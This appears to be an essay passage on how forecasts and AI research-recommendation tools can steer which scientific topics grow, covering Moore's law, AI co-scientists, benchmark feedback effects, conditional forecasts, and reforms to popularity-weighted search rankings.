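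Some forecasts are useful because people follow them. Moore's law began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip industry's roadmaps used it as a baseline, so that firms, investors and governments could coordinate their long-term plans. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it improved its chips more slowly than the law predicted.

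Topic A could benefit in the same way. If it needs a critical mass, many researchers may want to work on it but wait for others to go first. A credible forecast of 45% would let them start together.

But chipmakers had advantages that topic A's researchers lack. They broadly wanted the same thing, better chips, and anyone could check progress by counting components. Topic A's share of papers measures the effort going into the topic rather than its results, and researchers on other topics may lose funding and students as that share grows. Chip firms could also dispute a target through their own trade association, which published the roadmaps. Topic A's researchers have no such forum unless the company creates one.

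Coordination also spreads mistakes. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast advanced AI share social networks and incentives with AI laboratories, which can give the two groups correlated errors. If a whole field follows one forecast to topic A and the topic turns out to be a dead end, few people are left working on the topics that might have revealed the mistake.

### When a tool judges what is worth pursuing

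Many developers want their tools to recommend research as well as forecast it. Khosrowi argues that they often infer that research is worth doing because it is likely to happen. A tool may predict that someone will soon connect a material with a property because the connection is promising, because funding is available, or because two well-connected institutions work on them. A tool trained on past papers learns to use all of these clues, but only the first is a reason to pursue the work. A discovery also isn't worth making just because nobody would otherwise make it.

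Some developers train models on expert opinion instead. Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had 110 research group leaders of Germany's Max Planck Society rate 4,400 ideas generated by their system SciMuse. The leaders rated nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. Gu and Krenn then trained models to predict such ratings, for use where expert judgments are too expensive. A tool built on those models would steer students towards what senior scientists at one organisation find interesting, and the students might not know it.

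Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that a recommender could have on researchers. It could speed up work they would have done anyway, open up worthwhile work they would have missed, draw them into work not worth doing, crowd out worthwhile work, or save them from poor projects. Google's AI co-scientist, which generates and ranks hypotheses, shows how little a successful test reveals about the balance of these effects. A group at Imperial College London asked it how certain genes spread between bacteria, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched a mechanism that the group had confirmed but not yet published, which is evidence that it could speed up work people were already doing. The group also said that some of its other suggestions had opened new lines of research, but one group's experience can't show what such a tool would crowd out across a field.

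Khosrowi thinks a recommendation is a good intervention only if its values are clear, the community agrees with them, and following it actually promotes them. A tool that recommends topic A because it forecasts growth fails the first condition, since nobody knows how much of the forecast comes from the topic's merit and how much from money or fashion. Khosrowi objects to the obvious remedy, in which people set the goals and the tool looks for ways to reach them, because researchers often discover their goals along the way. For instance, machine-learning researchers took up many questions about fairness and bias only after their systems had raised them.

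People can also steer science through the tests they set for AI systems. *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) treats public evaluations of AI co-scientists as feedback that changes what the models become good at. Suppose geneticists contribute 900 problems to a prominent benchmark and soil ecologists contribute 100. Developers improve their models on the benchmark, and the models become much better assistants in genetics. Genetics then speeds up, attracts more researchers and produces more problems for the next benchmark. This can happen even if nobody has forecast that genetics will grow and every problem is valid.

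For this reason, Spelda and Stritecky argue that reviewers who accept problems for influential benchmarks should consider where the problems will steer the models, as well as whether the problems are valid. They advise keeping benchmarks diverse by making a model's score on them hard to predict from existing evaluations. If a new set of soil problems ranks models exactly as the genetics problems do, it probably gives developers little reason to build anything different. But reviewers would then be choosing which sciences get better assistants, and they would need a mandate for that, just as the company would for topic A.

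### What a forecaster can do

A company that doesn't want to choose topic A's future could keep its forecast private. But van Basshuysen repeats Karl Popper's objection that other people can reproduce a private prediction and publish it. This is especially easy for topic forecasts, which are made from public papers. If even one funder sees the forecast, secrecy also makes its influence harder to contest, because the researchers affected don't know the forecast exists. And students can't use a private forecast to avoid a crowded topic.

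Another option is to publish forecasts that depend on what people do. Ortmann reports that Winsberg and Harvard prefer such projections, which state what would happen under chosen conditions and leave the decision to others. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether acting would change that chance. For topic A, the company could publish a share of 12% without a new funding programme and 15% with one. The 12% could come from a counterfactual forecast, made as if nobody would read it.

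In the threshold field, the company could publish a conditional forecast that topic A will reach 45% if researchers expect it to reach at least 30%, and 5% if they expect at most 10%. A funder or scientific society could then hold an open debate and announce which outcome it wants. I think this is the most defensible way to handle such a field, because the people who lose out would know who made the decision.

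The main drawback is that the company would have to know the response function, which would require large, slow experiments that few fields can support. Conditional forecasts can also change their targets. Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly announces that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. The announcement worries people, and withdrawals by 5% are then enough to start a run. Forecasters may also have reasons to avoid conditional forecasts. According to the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists fear that forecasts that account for society's response would reduce the worry that drives that response. Someone who wants money for a neglected research topic might likewise prefer to publish only the bleak forecast.

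Disclosing uncertainty is easier, but a range can steer as much as a single figure. If the company publishes a range of 5% to 45% and readers act on the midpoint, 25%, topic A's share rises to 35%, and the next forecast raises it to 45%. A company that admits its uncertainty may lose influence to one that doesn't. Van Basshuysen quotes the economist Diane Coyle's remark that the public notices "confident statements of extreme views" more than careful analysis. The company could also disclose the values behind its forecast, but only in part. Winsberg and Harvard point out that modellers make so many small choices, and weigh so many of them implicitly, that they can rarely explain them all.

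Competition between forecasters would give readers a way to question any one of them, and van Basshuysen wants institutions that encourage it, but it doesn't guarantee that the better forecast wins. Suppose one company forecasts 10% for topic A, another forecasts 20%, and each reader responds to the forecast from the company she uses. If the readers split evenly, topic A's share is 15%. If 55% of them use the second company, the share is 16%, and it climbs to 45% once both companies retrain on that figure. Topic A then grows because the second company has more users. Competitors that use the same data and similar models would also share many errors. Sarma and colleagues recommend varied methods, independent checks of influential models, and forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. These measures would need funding, and in AI research the people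 qualified to do the checking often belong to the field they would be forecasting.

Search engines and recommenders can be adjusted in ways that a single published number can't. Dunivin and Smaldino propose giving popularity less weight in search rankings, or adding random noise to popularity scores so that papers that became popular early don't automatically stay ahead. A platform could also offer a ranking that favours papers of middling popularity. Users could set the weights of popularity, recency and relevance for each search, or ask a language model to adjust them and return direct links to the papers. They could then give popularity more weight when they need the standard reference on a subject and less when they are looking for neglected work.

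Dunivin and Smaldino argue for these changes but don't test them. In simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, randomised advice did well mainly on modular problems, while personalised advice did well more widely, which suggests that the changes would help unevenly. Giving popularity less weight would also reduce the shared references and vocabulary that help researchers work together, and it would show searchers more weak papers. Dunivin and Smaldino expect that most people won't engage deeply with user controls, although researchers would have more reason to than most. The platform's default ranking would therefore still determine much of what a field reads.
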